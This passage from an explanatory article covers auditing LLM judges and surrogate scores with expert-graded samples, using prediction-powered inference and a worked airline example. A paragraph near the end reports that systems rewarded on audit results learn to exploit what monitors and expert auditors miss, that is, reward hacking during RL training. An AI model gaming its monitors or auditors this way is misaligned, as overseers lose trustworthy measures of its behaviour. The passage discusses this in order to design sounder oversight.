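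A strong correlation can also come from mixing different kinds of change. In an example Schultzberg constructs, the score doesn't predict the outcome within either of two kinds of change, but one kind tends to raise both score and outcome and the other tends to lower both. When the two kinds are pooled, the squared correlation between score and outcome is 0.81. Correlations across whole models, such as the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, can mislead developers in the same way when used to judge small changes.

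### Correcting a score with a small sample

A developer who wants to know how good the current outputs are can have experts grade a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine such a sample with cheap scores for a much larger set. Let f be the surrogate's verdict on an output (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and Y the experts' verdict. The surrogate scores N outputs, and the experts grade n. The estimate of the true pass rate is

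(average of f over the N outputs) − (average of f − Y over the n graded outputs),

and its 95 percent margin of error is

±1.96 √(σ²_{f−Y}/n + σ²_f/N),

where σ²_{f−Y} and σ²_f are the variances of f − Y and f. The graded sample measures how far the surrogate is off on average, and the estimate subtracts that error.

Suppose the airline's agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which 80 percent pass the surrogate, and experts grade 300 of them:

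| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate passes | 190 | 50 |
| Surrogate fails | 5 | 55 |

In this sample the surrogate passes 240 outputs and the experts pass 195, a difference of 15 percentage points. The estimate is therefore 80 − 15 = 65 percent. The difference f − Y is 1 for the 50 false accepts, −1 for the 5 false rejects and 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.4. The margin is then

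1.96 √(0.16/300 + 0.16/10,000) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. (The formula assumes that the graded outputs are separate from the 10,000, which makes little difference here.) The experts' 300 grades alone would also give 65 percent, with a margin of 5.4 points.

The 10,000 surrogate verdicts narrowed the margin by only 0.8 points. The airline could have narrowed it as much with about 115 more expert grades, which would take roughly 20 hours at the pace of the experts who reviewed the benchmark records. Scoring a million outputs instead of 10,000 would reduce the margin only to 4.5 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how often the surrogate is wrong.

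This surrogate agrees with the experts on 82 percent of outputs, so it isn't especially bad. If its verdicts were unrelated to quality but it still passed 80 percent of outputs, the margin would be 7.1 points, and the airline would do better to ignore the scores. A refinement called PPI++ gives the surrogate a weight, estimated from the data, that falls towards 0 when the scores don't help. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this keeps the scores from widening the margin. For the airline's actual surrogate, the best weight is about 0.7, which gives a margin of 4.4 points.

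With the best weight, the result is worth as much as this number of expert grades:

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where ρ is the correlation between the surrogate's and the experts' verdicts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, based on simulations, and considers a judge model not worth using below 0.2. The airline's surrogate has 0.35. On comparisons from the chatbot ranking site LMArena, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's choices 68 percent of the time. If each side wins half the time and there are no ties, that is a ρ² of only 0.13, and adding GPT-5.2's verdicts on 10,000 comparisons to 300 human ones would be like having 345.

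### Errors that differ between versions

Judges that agree well with human raters can still need the correction. In an example from Arawjo, six judge models scored the quality of 860 student essays on four topics. Their average score agreed with human raters at a level usually called "substantial." Standard tests on the judges' scores found significant differences between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all the essays showed none (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated the essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. With a version of the correction above and 30 human-rated essays per topic, the differences were no longer significant (p = 0.31).

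Comparing two versions of a system has the same risk, because a judge model may make different errors on each. In Schultzberg's example, the new version is really 2 points better, but the judge recognises only 87 percent of its good outputs, compared with 90 percent of the old version's. The judge's scores therefore make the new version look 0.25 points worse. More test cases would make this estimate more precise without removing the bias, but expert grades on outputs from both versions would expose it.

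### When the experts are unsure

The 65 percent figure is an estimate of how often the experts would pass an output, which may differ from how often the outputs meet the goal. Suppose 65 percent of the outputs are really good, but each expert verdict has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The experts will then pass 62 percent on average, and grading more outputs won't bring that average closer to 65. METR allowed for this kind of noise when it adjusted its maintainers' merge rates.

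When several experts grade each output, their random mistakes partly cancel. Netflix uses this method to test the judge models that check its short explanations of why it recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations a week. The researchers treat the majority verdict as correct and score the judge model and each rater against it. The judge passes if its score is no more than two standard deviations below the raters' average.

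If three raters match the majority on 90, 94 and 98 percent of explanations, the judge has to reach 86 percent. If they match it on 70, 82 and 94 percent, the judge needs only 58 percent. Kong and colleagues let the threshold vary so that the judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard. But on a contested criterion almost any judge can then pass, which makes the audit a weak test of whether the surrogate tracks the goal.

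Majority votes are also misleading if experts disagree because they want different things. If half the airline's managers want the agent to offer a cabin upgrade as a way around the fare rules and half don't, another vote won't resolve the disagreement. The airline could settle the policy first, or it could have the audit estimate the share of managers who would accept each output, which is well defined even when they disagree. Arawjo warns that the correction can't create agreement, and recommends human grading without a judge model when people don't reach substantial agreement.

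### How often to repeat the audit

Netflix audits its judges weekly because its catalogue keeps changing. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes another recommendation system, whose judges are audited at major version updates. During training, the number of steps since the last audit probably matters more than the number of days. The medical model trained with a weak judge peaked midway through training, so an audit at the end would have come too late to prevent the decline.

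But small audits can miss a decline. Two audits like the airline's, each with a margin of 4.6 points, can measure the change between them only to within about 6.5 points. Narrowing that to 3 points would take nearly 1,600 expert grades per audit. A few large audits may therefore be better than many small ones, with cheaper checks in between to decide when the next audit is due. A fast rise in the surrogate's score is a good reason to audit early, but audits are still needed when the score is flat.

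Repeated audits also need different confidence intervals. If the airline audits 20 times with fresh samples, the chance that at least one 95 percent interval misses the true value is 64 percent. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that ordinary intervals generally lose their guarantee when the decision to stop auditing depends on the data. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals with a guarantee that covers all of them together, so a developer can check the interval after every batch of grades.

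An audit also has to cover the outputs that the surrogate approves. Suppose a company releases a change immediately if its score rises a lot, and runs a live test only when the result is unclear. The company never learns how the high-scoring changes turned out. Schultzberg proves that no test on the remaining data can detect a breakdown of the surrogate among the high-scoring changes, and recommends sending a random share of those changes to live tests.

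### Keeping the audit independent

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the surrogate is independent of the graded sample. Suppose the airline's engineers study the 50 false accepts in their sample and add rules that catch all of them, but the rules catch only half of the false accepts among the other 9,700 outputs. The surrogate's pass rate drops to about 71 percent. In the graded sample it now has no false accepts and 5 false rejects, so the correction adds 1.7 points. The estimate becomes 73 percent, although the true figure is still 65. Grading a new random sample of 300 would bring the estimate back to about 65. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments, such as changing a judge's prompt after seeing where it disagrees with people, to p-hacking.

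Using audits to choose between versions also inflates the chosen version's result. If the airline audits 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the best result, that version will on average look more than 4 points better than it is. Auditing the chosen version again on new outputs corrects this.

Rewarding the system for its audit results does more damage, because training then favours whatever the auditors miss. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that realistic monitors used during training did worse than their accuracy on validation data predicted. The system can learn to exploit the expert auditors too, so the developer needs other experts, or another kind of evidence, to check whether it does.

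Kong and colleagues test the judge on each new explanation before adding it to the examples used for tuning, which keeps their audits mostly independent. However, the raters and the judge follow the same guidelines, so an omission in the guidelines wouldn't reduce their agreement. Reviewers found explanations that met every required criterion but were still confusing, and the agreement figures did not reflect this.
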